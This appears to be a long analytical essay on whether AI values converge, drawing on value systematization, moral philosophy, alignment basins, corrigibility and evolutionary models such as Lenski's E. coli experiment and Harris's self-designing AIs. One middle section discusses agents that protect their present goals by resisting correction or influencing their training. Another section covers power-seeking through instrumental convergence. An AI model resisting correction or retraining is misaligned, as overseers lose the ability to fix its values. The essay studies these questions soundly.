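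The two processes can work together. If one broad value absorbs all but one of a model's values, the leftover value accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, so dropping it becomes an easy way to simplify. Concretization could also remove a hidden bad goal. A model that behaves well only to serve such a goal earns the same reward as one that simply values behaving well. If the hidden goal rarely affects the model's behaviour, training might discard it and keep the good behaviour as an end in itself.

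Ngo's account therefore implies that values become fewer and broader only where the pressure for simplicity outweighs conservatism and the training environment is varied enough to keep broad values useful. It doesn't imply that they end in one place, because where they settle would depend on which narrow values came first, which concepts the model had, how conservative it was and which broad value it reached first.

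### Whether conflicting values need repair

Commenters on the essay question whether the direction exists. Ngo argues that a highly capable mind will be able to notice and correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. Wei Dai asks why a conflict between values needs correcting, since an agent could act on whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people constantly do without thinking about it. Dai also asks what "not making sense" would mean for a value. A confused belief eventually leads to wrong predictions, but it is less clear what errors would result from a confused value.

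Ngo argues for repair on the grounds that the alternative can be arbitrary. Many people say that it is right to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a group of people, that it is wrong to push someone onto the tracks to stop it, and that acting through a lever is morally no different from acting with one's hands. If an agent settles such conflicts by the strength of each rule, the answer depends heavily on small details in how it represents the rules, because they conflict only in rare cases. The agent then behaves erratically in those cases, but this leads to change only if something penalises it. The agent might itself want well-defined preferences, or inconsistent answers might earn less reward. Without either, Dai's agent could keep its conflicts indefinitely.

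An agent could also resolve conflicts without any broader value. One commenter suggests that it could add a special case each time, so that different rules win in different situations. Chess players seem to learn this way. Beginners memorise fixed values for the pieces, while experts use finer and finer rules with many exceptions. Another commenter replies that all of a chess player's rules serve the single aim of winning. But it is part of the dispute whether morality has a comparable aim, and the commenter gives no reason to think it does. If values developed like chess skill but without such an aim, experience would make them more detailed.

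A third objection is that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z for their own sake gains no reason to care about a simple value W instead when it discovers that W generates all three. For example, someone who cares only about Alice and Bob may support policies that help everyone, because that is an efficient way to help those two, without coming to care about anyone else. On this view, people drift towards broad values because they forget which of their goals were means, which an ideal agent would not do.

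Ngo replies that a broader understanding often changes the narrow concept. An agent might care about one particular gear in a machine, then learn that the gear repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. It is no longer clear what counts as the same gear, but "the gear that moves the piston" remains well defined, so caring about that is simpler. The commenter answers that this agent has discovered what it valued all along rather than changed its values. By the end of the exchange, Ngo claims only that agents will systematize insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as their picture of the world is incomplete and they want well-defined preferences across many situations. The commenter accepts that the process is real but doubts that a preference for simplicity is strong enough to matter much. That preference would have to outweigh the values it was simplifying, and the simplest option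 would be to have no values at all.

The human evidence is also open to doubt. One commenter says that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seem to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with the rest of the mind and sometimes suppresses it. Another compares stated principles to a map and actual values to the territory, and says that people who follow the map where it is wrong will tend to feel bad afterwards, because their old values are still there. Ngo replies to the broader criticism by saying that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, so something real varies between them and needs explaining, even if the process rarely finishes. He also warns against generalising from human morality, since people feel little urge to systematize their taste in food.

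Dai offers other explanations for why people simplify their morals. Explicit reasoning requires values short enough to state, philosophers gain status by proposing elegant theories, and simple values are easier to display to a community. He says he isn't sure how any of this applies to AI. A language model might pick up the habit of simplifying from human writing. It could then describe its values with one neat principle while its choices followed many separate tendencies. To find out whether the principle guides its choices, researchers would have to look at cases where the principle and the older values would lead to different actions.

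### What coherence requires

The most common argument that capable agents must resolve conflicts among their values is that inconsistent preferences can cost them money. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader offers a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with an apple again, but three pence poorer. The trader can repeat this cycle, which philosophers call a money pump, until the agent runs out of money.

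The agent can stop the pump by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it reverses the preference for cherries over apples, its ranking becomes apple, banana, cherry. If it reverses the preference for apples over bananas, the ranking becomes banana, cherry, apple. If it reverses the preference for bananas over cherries, the ranking becomes cherry, apple, banana. Each reversal puts a different fruit at the top. The argument shows that something has to change but gives no reason to prefer one reversal to another. An agent that reverses whichever preference it notices first will end up with a ranking that depends on the order in which the offers came.

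Once the repair removes this particular pressure, the agent's ranking can stay where it is. Coherence can therefore lead to a stable ranking, but a great many rankings would qualify. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues showed to language models can be put in strict order in 500 factorial ways, a number with 1,135 digits, and all of those rankings are transitive. Models that show fewer cycles as they grow could be moving towards any of them.

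Coherence may not even require a complete ranking. Suppose an agent prefers a large apple to a small one but has no preference between either apple and a banana. It might swap the large apple for the banana, then the banana for the small apple, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Its ranking is still incomplete, but nobody can exploit the agent in this way.

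Whether behaviour counts as incoherent also depends on what the agent cares about. If it enjoys making swaps, three swaps for three pence may be a good bargain. An agent's preferences can cover the history of events as well as the final result, so behaviour that seems irrational to an observer may fit a consistent ranking. A coherence argument must first assume what counts as a loss, and that assumption is already a claim about what the agent values.

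### Whether reflection leads to the same morality

Reflection might narrow the choice of values where coherence does not. If there are moral truths, agents that think hard enough might discover them, much as separate civilisations could discover the same theorems. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), if moral realism is true, meaning that moral values are objective and independent of anyone's nature, an AI could discover these values and adopt them. An AI that is a genuine moral agent would then share human values only to the extent that humans had found the right ones, and it would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. The paper gives this at most a decent chance, since even if moral values are real, what they are and how anyone discovers them are open questions.

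If greater intelligence led every system to the same moral values, those values would be a determinate endpoint in the full sense, because they would not depend on starting values or on training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that this would happen. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) summarizes the thesis as, roughly, the claim that there is no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals. On this view, a system may be very good at working out how to achieve things and still have any final goal, and making it more capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the objective moral good. Bostrom's well-known example is an AI that is brilliant at planning and wants only to make paperclips. If that combination is possible, intelligence by itself does not force moral convergence.

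*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against separating intelligence from values. On its account, knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms because both serve survival and growth. What an animal learns depends on what it needs, so its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". The paper therefore considers the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. This argument is a good reason to expect particular kinds of intelligence to come with particular kinds of values, but a weaker reason to expect them all to arrive at the same values, since organisms with different needs would learn and value different things.

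The two sides are partly answering different questions. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, while the evolutionary argument concerns which ones actually arise. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, an essay that defends a different route to convergence, accepts the thesis but calls it uninformative. Agents come into existence only through evolution or deliberate construction, and both processes favour some goals over others. Some goals are also self-defeating. An AI that wanted all AIs destroyed immediately would destroy itself, so we are unlikely to encounter one. The range of likely goals is therefore much smaller than the range of possible ones, but convergence to a single endpoint would still require an argument that reflection or selection eliminates the remaining differences.

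A defender of moral convergence has to establish at least that moral truths exist, that reflection can find them from many starting points, and that finding them changes what an agent wants. The orthogonality thesis mainly challenges the last step, because a paperclip maximiser could in principle answer moral questions correctly and still pursue only paperclips. Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby at least somewhat motivated not to do it. If so, a machine that predicted the right answers without being motivated by them would not have made moral judgements. This reply preserves the link between judgement and motivation, but it leaves open whether increasing intelligence would lead an AI to make such judgements.

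The behaviour of language models doesn't settle this question. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give all living humans tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad uses the exchange to argue that developers need not write goals into such systems as crude instructions. The refusal is weak evidence of convergence under reflection, because the model had learned from human writing and from its developers' training. A system that reached the same conclusion from a very different starting point would be a better test.

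Reflection may also be unable to find moral truths. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine arguments that use the origin of values to challenge their justification. In an example they adapt, someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that a pill caused the belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but that person no longer has a good reason to hold it. If natural selection shaped human values without tracking moral truth, people may likewise lack a good reason to hold those values. An AI that learned its values from human writing would have inherited values with the same origin.

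Debunking arguments could change an AI's values in different directions. Some philosophers argue that evolution undermines selfish values but leaves universal benevolence intact. Others use debunking arguments against retributive values, duties that ignore consequences, or favouring one's own species. On the most ambitious version, all our values are deeply mistaken and we could not know how to get from them to the correct ones. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, and that an AI could revise its values in response to one whether or not it was sound. Two systems that reflected equally carefully but gave these arguments different weight could end up with very different values.

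Whether values converge also depends on the nature of moral truth. The philosopher Sharon Street responds to the debunking problem with constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from the attitudes of actual moral thinkers. Dale and Saad explain that, on this view, if evolution had taken a different course, it would have produced different attitudes and therefore different moral facts. Reflection could then work perfectly and still lead different kinds of agents to different endpoints. Models trained on much the same human text might converge because they start with similar attitudes, but their endpoint would depend on the text.

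### Systems that try to learn human values

A more practical argument for an endpoint considers AI systems that aim to learn what people value. Such a system treats its current idea of human values as a guess and keeps improving it, so it could start with errors and correct them. Alignment, meaning a match between an AI's goals and human values, would then have a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which systems move toward it.

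Suppose an assistant tries to match the answer length a user prefers, short or long, and initially puts the probability of "short" at 10%. The user then cuts down three drafts in a row. If each cut is four times as likely from a user who prefers short answers, the odds go from 1 to 9 up to 64 to 9, a probability of 88%. An assistant that started at 90% would reach 99.8%. Further evidence moves both towards certainty, despite their opposite initial guesses. An assistant that started at exactly zero would stay there, so it is outside the basin.

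*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues that sufficiently capable systems would have such a basin even if nobody designed them as value learners, provided that they start close enough to alignment. Such a system could work out for itself that it ought to learn human values. The essay names three requirements:

- The system must be willing to change the way it chooses between outcomes, and must stay willing after each change.
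- It must direct those changes towards what humans want, which means that it has to care about this already as well as know it.
- Its changes must make overall progress and never carry it out of the basin along the way, which calls for enough skill to help with a difficult research project.

The essay then sets out a 23-step argument that could persuade an AI to start. The key step is the claim that living things get their purposes from evolution, while constructed things get theirs from whoever made them. On this view, an AI's purpose is what its makers intended, or would have intended if they had known more and thought better. Since its makers were fallible, its current goals probably contain mistakes, and it ought to help correct them.

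A commenter objects that the argument from purpose uses "purpose" to mean both the reason somebody made a thing and the aim the thing itself pursues. An AI could understand exactly what its designers intended, notice that they had given it a faulty goal, and carry on pursuing that goal. The argument therefore gives a system a reason to correct itself only if the system already cares about its makers' intentions.

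The essay largely accepts this limit. It considers a range of AIs, from one devoted to its makers' interests to one as self-interested as an evolved animal. Near the devoted end, the AI accepts the argument and gives up its remaining self-interest. Near the other end, the AI might agree with every step and still refuse to change. A balance point lies somewhere between, where a slight push either way decides the outcome, like the hump in the two-valley loss. The author thinks the basin on the devoted side is more than negligible in size, but warns that language models could easily fall outside it because they are trained on human text, which is full of self-interest.

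A value learner can also misread its evidence. Suppose the assistant in the drafts example wrongly assumes that cuts are four times as likely from people who prefer long answers. After the same three cuts, an assistant that began with a 10% probability that the person prefers short answers is at 0.2%, and one that began at 90% is at 12%. Both are converging on the wrong answer, and more cuts would make them surer of it. The commenter also objects that although developers no longer have to specify good behaviour, they have to specify how behaviour reveals values, and errors there can grow as the system learns. The essay's author replies that a value learner converges by construction as long as its initial assumptions aren't badly wrong, and that language models already contain a great deal of information about human values. How wrong those assumptions can be before the learner converges on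 the wrong values remains an open question.

Even a correct process might have more than one endpoint. The essay considers two slightly different ways of being fully aligned. If they sit at −1 and +1 on a horizontal line and a system starts 10 units above the midpoint, moving down to 9 units brings it from 10.05 to 9.06 units away from each. Every step down brings it closer to both until it reaches the midpoint, where any step towards one is a step away from the other. Until then, the system does not have to choose, and an observer could not tell from its steady progress that there are two endpoints. The essay also says that the full optimum may not be well defined, in which case only a direction of improvement exists. It leaves open which group of people the AI should learn from, and different groups would give different targets.

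A related idea requires only that the AI be corrigible, which *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* uses to mean that it tends to let humans change its values. Christiano suggested that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, because an agent that only roughly knows its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want that knowledge to improve. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* explains this as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find problems, understand them and design fixes. On that description, the engineers make the improvements and the AI just doesn't interfere. If the engineers overlook a fault or want the wrong thing, even a perfectly corrigible system will end up with the wrong values. The endpoint would then depend on the overseers, whose own values may change as they use the AI.

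### Protecting present goals

An agent with other goals may try to prevent such corrections. If it wants to make paperclips, a future version of itself that wants something else will make fewer of them, so the change is bad by its present standards. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* generalizes this argument. If U is the agent's present way of choosing and U′ is a proposed replacement, an agent with any self-consistent U will prefer to keep it, because U′ would sometimes choose outcomes that U ranks lower. An agent with U′ would approve of the switch for the same reason, so neither agent's preference shows which way of choosing is better.

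Goal preservation of this kind would keep whatever values the agent already had, without pulling them towards any particular endpoint. A model that became able to protect its goals early in training might keep a collection of narrow values. If it gained that ability a few months later, it might instead keep the broad value that had replaced them. Stable values in one model would therefore give researchers no reason to conclude that other models were heading towards the same ones.

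The essay argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would escape this. The agent would notice that U was always going to reject the change, treat that rejection as uninformative, and ask instead which option was closer to what its makers would ideally have wanted. People do something similar when they reflect on their values and decide to change them. But U's rejection is uninformative only about which option is closer to that ideal. For an agent that wants only paperclips, the rejection correctly indicates that the change would mean fewer paperclips, and the agent has no other concern. Only an agent that already gives some weight to a standard outside its current goals has a reason to look further.

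An agent that wants to preserve its goals must also influence or avoid its training, because gradient descent changes its parameters regardless of what it wants. If its values conflict, it may not have one stable judgment about a proposed change, which leaves room for systematization until the conflicts are gone.

### Shared means and shared ends

Agents with different final goals may still behave alike. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as resources and continued existence, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, an agent that wants to build libraries and one that wants to plant forests might both begin by raising money. An observer who saw only this stage could easily conclude that their values had converged, even though they would go on to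 spend the money differently.

Even the similarity in behaviour is less certain than it sounds. Thorstad points out that the instrumental convergence thesis combines the claim that something such as money would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals at once and won't always sacrifice the others. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments that AI will disempower humanity need the still stronger claim that many agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and he argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish it. His objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim, and many AIs could tend to seek useful resources without going to extremes.

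Means can turn into ends, however, and this is the most plausible way for instrumental convergence to make final values more alike. Training often rewards curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources because they help with many tasks. Ngo suggests that an AI might come to want these things for their own sake and then systematize them into gaining power over the world. He calls such values convergent final goals. A commenter finds this less plausible than the usual account, and observes that human political movements have sought power to help people or change institutions. Ngo replies that an AI's final goals are probably related to whatever training rewarded, which will include these useful things. He adds that curiosity and success are close to being final goals for many people too.

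If Ngo is right, developers who train their models separately on broad sets of tasks might still produce systems that share some final values. How similar the systems became would depend on what else training had rewarded, since a model that also valued honesty or human welfare might systematize those values instead of a desire for resources, or keep both.

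## What evolutionary theory says about direction and endpoints

Arguments that training or competition will push AI systems toward particular values often borrow from evolutionary biology. Natural selection makes some traits more common because their carriers reproduce more. Biologists call reproductive success fitness, so a type of organism with a fitness of 3 leaves three offspring per parent. In mathematical models, selection is guaranteed to raise fitness and eventually take a population to the highest level available only under narrow conditions. In one laboratory experiment, bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations.

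### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it from the following quantities:

- x_n is the share of the population that belongs to type n.
- f_n is the fitness of type n, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population.
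- z_n is the value of the trait in type n, and z̄ is the population's average.
- z′_n is the average value among the offspring of type n. It differs from z_n if offspring mutate.

Selection changes the share of type n from x_n to x_n·f_n/f̄, so a type with twice the average fitness doubles its share. Call this new share s_n. The next generation's average is the sum of s_n·z′_n over all types. Subtracting the old average, and separating the effect of selection from the effect of mutation, gives

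change in z̄ = Σ(s_n − x_n)·z_n + Σ s_n·(z′_n − z_n)

The first sum, the selection term, equals the covariance between f/f̄ and z, which is positive when types with more of the trait reproduce more. The second sum, the mutation term, is the average difference between parents and their offspring.

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher was interested in the case where the trait is fitness itself. Without mutation, offspring have the same fitness as their parents and the second sum is zero. The covariance of f/f̄ with f is the variance of fitness divided by its average, so

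change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄

In one version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from 1930, average fitness changes at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness can't fall. It rises until all the survivors have the same fitness.

Suppose half of a population has a fitness of 1 and half has a fitness of 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the theorem predicts a rise of 0.5. Counting offspring gives the same result. The fitter type produces three quarters of the next generation, whose average fitness is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5. Over later generations the average approaches 3.

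Fisher's theorem gives both a direction and an endpoint, but the endpoint depends on the starting population. Without mutation, no new types can appear, so the final fitness is the highest present at the start. A population that started with fitnesses of 1 and 2 would stop at 2. If two types tie for the highest fitness, both survive in their original ratio, as tied answers do in preference optimisation with a weak penalty.

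### Why average fitness can fall

Now suppose that 40% of the fitter type's offspring mutate into the less fit type. Selection still raises the average from 2 to 2.5. But the offspring of the fitter type now have an average fitness of 2.2 instead of 3, and they make up three quarters of the new generation, so mutation lowers the average by 0.6. The average ends the generation at 1.9, below where it started. It keeps falling toward 1.8, where the two effects cancel.

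A population with only 10% of the fitter type starts at an average fitness of 1.2 and rises to the same 1.8. The endpoint is determinate because every population that includes some of the fitter type reaches it. Harris explains that a model with a finite number of types, fixed fitnesses and fixed mutation rates generally has one stable mix of types. Selection and mutation balance at this mix, and in the example its average fitness is well below the fitter type's 3.

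Mutation can even make a population settle around a lower peak when a higher one exists. Harris considers types that vary continuously along d dimensions. Fitness follows a bell curve around a peak of height f_max, and offspring differ from their parents by random amounts that also follow a bell curve. Let ν be the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. In the long run, a population centred on the peak multiplies each generation by

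λ = f_max · (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

With two dimensions, the exponent d/2 is 1. A narrow peak of height 2 with ν = 1 then gives a λ of about 0.76, and a broad peak of height 1 with ν = 0.01 gives about 0.90. The population on the broad, lower peak grows about 18% faster per generation and eventually outnumbers the one on the narrow peak. This happens because offspring born near the top of the narrow peak often land far down its sides, while those on the broad peak mostly land where they can reproduce. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed it.

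The result depends on the size of the mutations as well as on the shape of the peaks.

| Peak | λ with the mutations above | λ with mutations a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|
| Height 2, narrow | 0.76 | 1.81 |
| Height 1, broad | 0.90 | 0.99 |

When mutations are smaller, the population ends up on the taller fitness peak. Predicting where a population will end up therefore requires knowing how offspring vary, even when the fitness of every possible type is known.

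These models hold each type's fitness fixed, but in real environments it changes. Most peppered moths in England were light-coloured until factory soot blackened some cities. Dark moths became more common there because birds had more trouble seeing them, and light moths dominated again once the pollution fell. Selection favoured camouflage throughout, but the best-camouflaged colour changed from light to dark and back.

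The population can also change its own environment. Suppose each bush in a field leaves 10 seedlings. Some bushes evolve trunks and become trees, which shade their neighbours. A tree leaves 2 more seedlings than a bush in the same field, but shade reduces every plant's output by 0.06 seedlings for each percentage point of trees in the field. Trees do better than bushes at every stage, so they take over, but they then shade each other and leave only 6 seedlings each. Selection has acted in one direction throughout and has lowered average fitness by 40%.

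Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. Such selection need not lead to an endpoint, even if it clearly favors one type over another at every stage. For example, some bacteria make a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects themselves. Once only protected bacteria remain, making the toxin uses resources without any benefit, so cells that make only the antidote do better. When the toxin has disappeared, the antidote has no benefit either, and cells that make neither take over. The population is then vulnerable to the toxin again, and the cycle can restart.

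### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

Even with fixed fitnesses, a real population may be unable to reach its stable mix in any reasonable time because there are so many possible genomes. Biologists can still test whether adaptation stops when the external environment stays constant. In 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory started twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid with a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the food runs out, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw them and grow them in the same flask as their descendants. Fitness in this experiment is the growth rate of the evolved population divided by that of its competitor.

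Early beneficial mutations had large effects, and *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how progress then slowed substantially. That could mean that the populations were approaching a ceiling, but growth can also slow forever without having one. The researchers compared two curves for average fitness w after t generations:

- w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4431), a hyperbola, which can never exceed 1.70;
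- w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.095, a power law, which has no upper limit.

Under the power law, each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. Both curves fit the first 50,000 generations well, though the power law fit better. Their predictions for later generations differ more clearly.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested these predictions with more than 1,100 competitions. They used nine of the twelve populations because the standard test no longer worked on the other three. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the bacteria's fitness rose by 5.1%, compared with the 1.3% predicted by the hyperbola and the 3.9% predicted by the power law. Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both halves of the period.

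The test counts strongly against that ceiling, though a higher one could still exist. The researchers themselves conclude only that adaptation can continue indefinitely "or at least for a long time". *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes how a power law arises when lineages with different helpful mutations compete and each mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) analysed 50,000 generations of the same experiment and found that slowing fitness gains alone do little to distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations do not directly affect each other's benefits.

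Whether fitness appears to level off can also depend on how it is measured. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compared fitness per generation with fitness per daily cycle. Suppose one population doubles 6 times in a day while the ancestor beside it doubles 4 times, and another doubles 3.2 times while the ancestor doubles twice. The first is fitter per cycle because it has the larger lead in doublings, 2 against 1.2, but the second is fitter per generation because it has the higher ratio, 1.6 against 1.5. When Fink and Manhart reanalysed the *E. coli* data, they found the long-term rise with both measures, but the two measures gave different rankings of the populations at almost every time point and a different fittest population overall. In a simulation with invented but plausible changes in growth, fitness per cycle levelled off early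 while fitness per generation kept rising.

### Contingency against convergence

The bacteria also bear on an older dispute about whether evolution would produce the same results if it ran again. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who expected that if the history of life were rewound to some earlier point and replayed, it would take a radically different path. Gould called this dependence on earlier events contingency.

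The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes the opposite view in *Evolution* (2010), which presents evolution as a predictable science. He relies on convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same solution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two very different groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail-like filament. Some members of both groups also evolved similar ways of living in extreme salt or heat.

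One source of contingency is epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect in any genome, earlier mutations would not affect which later ones helped. But suppose mutation B helps only cells that already have mutation A. A population that acquires some other mutation first may then evolve differently, even in the same environment.

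Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations all evolved from the same starting point. According to Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Lenski at first thought they were all following a uniform path. The liquid they grow in contains citrate, a potential food that *E. coli* cannot use when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, describes this inability as one of the species' defining traits. By about generation 31,500, a few cells in one population could grow weakly on citrate. Further mutations improved the ability, and the population expanded several-fold after generation 33,000. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 70,000 generations.

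*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) is the primary account of the bacteria that evolved to use citrate. The trait appeared only once, which could have been luck if it needed just one very rare mutation. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes how Zachary Blount tested this in three experiments, using frozen samples to restart evolution from different points in the population's past. If one rare mutation were enough, bacteria from every period should have been equally likely to evolve the trait. But in all three experiments, bacteria from later generations evolved it much more often than bacteria from earlier ones.

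Something in the population's history had therefore made citrate use easier to evolve. In the original ancestor, the rate of mutation to citrate use was too low to measure, at less than four in ten trillion per cell division. Competition may also have affected the timing. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the population had to keep its potential to evolve the trait until competition subsided.

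These findings support Gould on the citrate trait, but only for one environment. The bacteria received glucose every day, so they could thrive without citrate. A population with nothing else to eat would be under much stronger selection to use citrate, and the ability might then arise often. Conway Morris could also point out that the populations were otherwise much alike. All nine that Lenski and colleagues tested kept getting fitter under the same conditions, and the differences between them were subtle. Those differences were still statistically significant after tens of thousands of generations, and variation in mutation rates explained only some of them. How far the populations converged therefore depends on whether one compares their growth rates, which were similar, or their ability to eat citrate, which only one had.

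Contingency and convergence can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* defines contingency as one helpful mutation depending on earlier ones. If nearly every population acquires the earlier mutation, the later one can follow in nearly all of them. A process in which order matters may therefore still have a predictable outcome if the order is predictable.

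*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018) distinguishes experiments that start with identical populations from experiments that put already diverged populations in the same environment. The first kind resembles training copies of one model with different random seeds. The second comes closer to testing for a determinate endpoint because it shows whether a shared pressure can erase existing differences.

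The arrival of the citrate users also shows how much an apparently constant environment can change. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that bacteria unable to use citrate survived beside them, living on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released. Selection was frequency-dependent, meaning that each group's success depended on how common the other was. The two groups coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the group that couldn't use citrate died out. Someone studying the population during that time might well have thought the balance was permanent.

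### Selection among AIs that design their successors

Evolutionary reasoning applies to AI most directly if AI systems reproduce in some sense. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks made an early, informal argument that selection among AI systems could favour traits that harm people. Harris has since mathematically modelled systems that design their own successors. Designing a successor is a much larger change than a language model rewriting its own prompt, because the successor may share little or none of its parent's code.

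Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a lineage can lose a trait and later regain it. Harris replaces these mutations with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program branches into the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. No branch leads back to an earlier program, so every generation consists of new programs and the model has no stable mix of types like the one in the mutation example.

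A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources people allocate to its descendants. People might base this amount on how well the program performs a set task, or on their own judgement of its work. They therefore control which programs multiply, but only among the successors that existing programs make available.

Average fitness can fall in this model even if nobody changes the criteria. Suppose each program designs only one successor, and fitness halves each time, from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on. Fitness falls toward zero because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris acknowledges that it seems odd for a capable AI to design something worse than itself, but a worse design could be a necessary step toward a much better one.

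A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. If they start out equally common, A's lineage is four times as large as B's after one generation. B's lineage overtakes it in the sixth generation and makes up about 99% of the total by the twentieth. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a lineage its lineage exponent, which is 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B. Formally, it is the limit of the t-th root of Z(t), where Z(t) is the size of the lineage after t generations, starting from 1. Some lineages have no such limit, because their average growth factor never settles. This happens, for example, if fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in periods that lengthen fast enough.

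A descendant's lineage exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because everything the descendant's lineage produces also belongs to the ancestor's lineage. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 0.5 or 1.5. The next step changes fitness by 0.25 in either direction, the one after by 0.125, and so on. Descendants of the 0.5 program can get arbitrarily close to a fitness of 1 but never reach it, while those of the 1.5 program can get arbitrarily close to 2. Over the generations, selection removes every lineage in which a step lowered fitness, and the surviving programs approach a fitness of 2.

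This happens only because many lineages compete. If a developer ran a single successor at each step and happened to start with the 0.5 program, fitness would stay below 1 however long the process continued. A population's fitness can therefore have a determinate limit even when the outcome of any one lineage depends on its first step.

### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable value under two assumptions. The first is that fitness is bounded, so no program can exceed some fixed level. The second, called η-locking, is that every program has at least some minimum probability η (eta) of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and can produce only locked copies. Programs may approach the highest reachable value without ever attaining it, as in the last example.

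The proof shows that very fit locked copies eventually outnumber everything else. Let the highest reachable fitness be 2 and η be 0.1, and consider the locked copies with a fitness above 1.9. Some program can reach 1.95, say, and its locked copies multiply by 1.95 each generation. The rest of the population multiplies by at most 1.9, because it contains only two kinds of program. Those with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't grow faster than that. Fitter programs that aren't locked have at most 2 offspring each, and at least a tenth of these join the fit locked group, leaving at most 1.8 outside it. The locked group therefore takes over, and since the same argument works for any threshold below 2, average fitness approaches 2.

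Both assumptions are important. Suppose that instead of η-locking, each program only has a probability of at least η of designing a successor as fit as itself. That successor's descendants may then be worse, and Harris gives an example in which average fitness oscillates forever. He can guarantee only that the long-run geometric average of fitness is at least η times the maximum, or 0.2 with the numbers above. If fitness has no upper bound, a large share of the population may have very low fitness at any given time, even with η-locking. A few new programs may be so successful that they outweigh all the earlier locked copies, while most of their successors fail.

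Developers could arrange something like locking by continuing to run unmodified copies of older systems, but it is harder to ensure that those copies keep their fitness. If people compare systems when allocating computing resources, an old system will lose resources as its rivals improve, just as a bush loses light when its neighbours become trees. Harris's model leaves out such interactions, as well as communication between AIs, changes in how they design successors in response to each other, and the merging of code from different lineages. These omissions matter because frequency-dependent selection is one of the main reasons that fitness fails to rise in biology.

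### Maximum fitness is not one set of values

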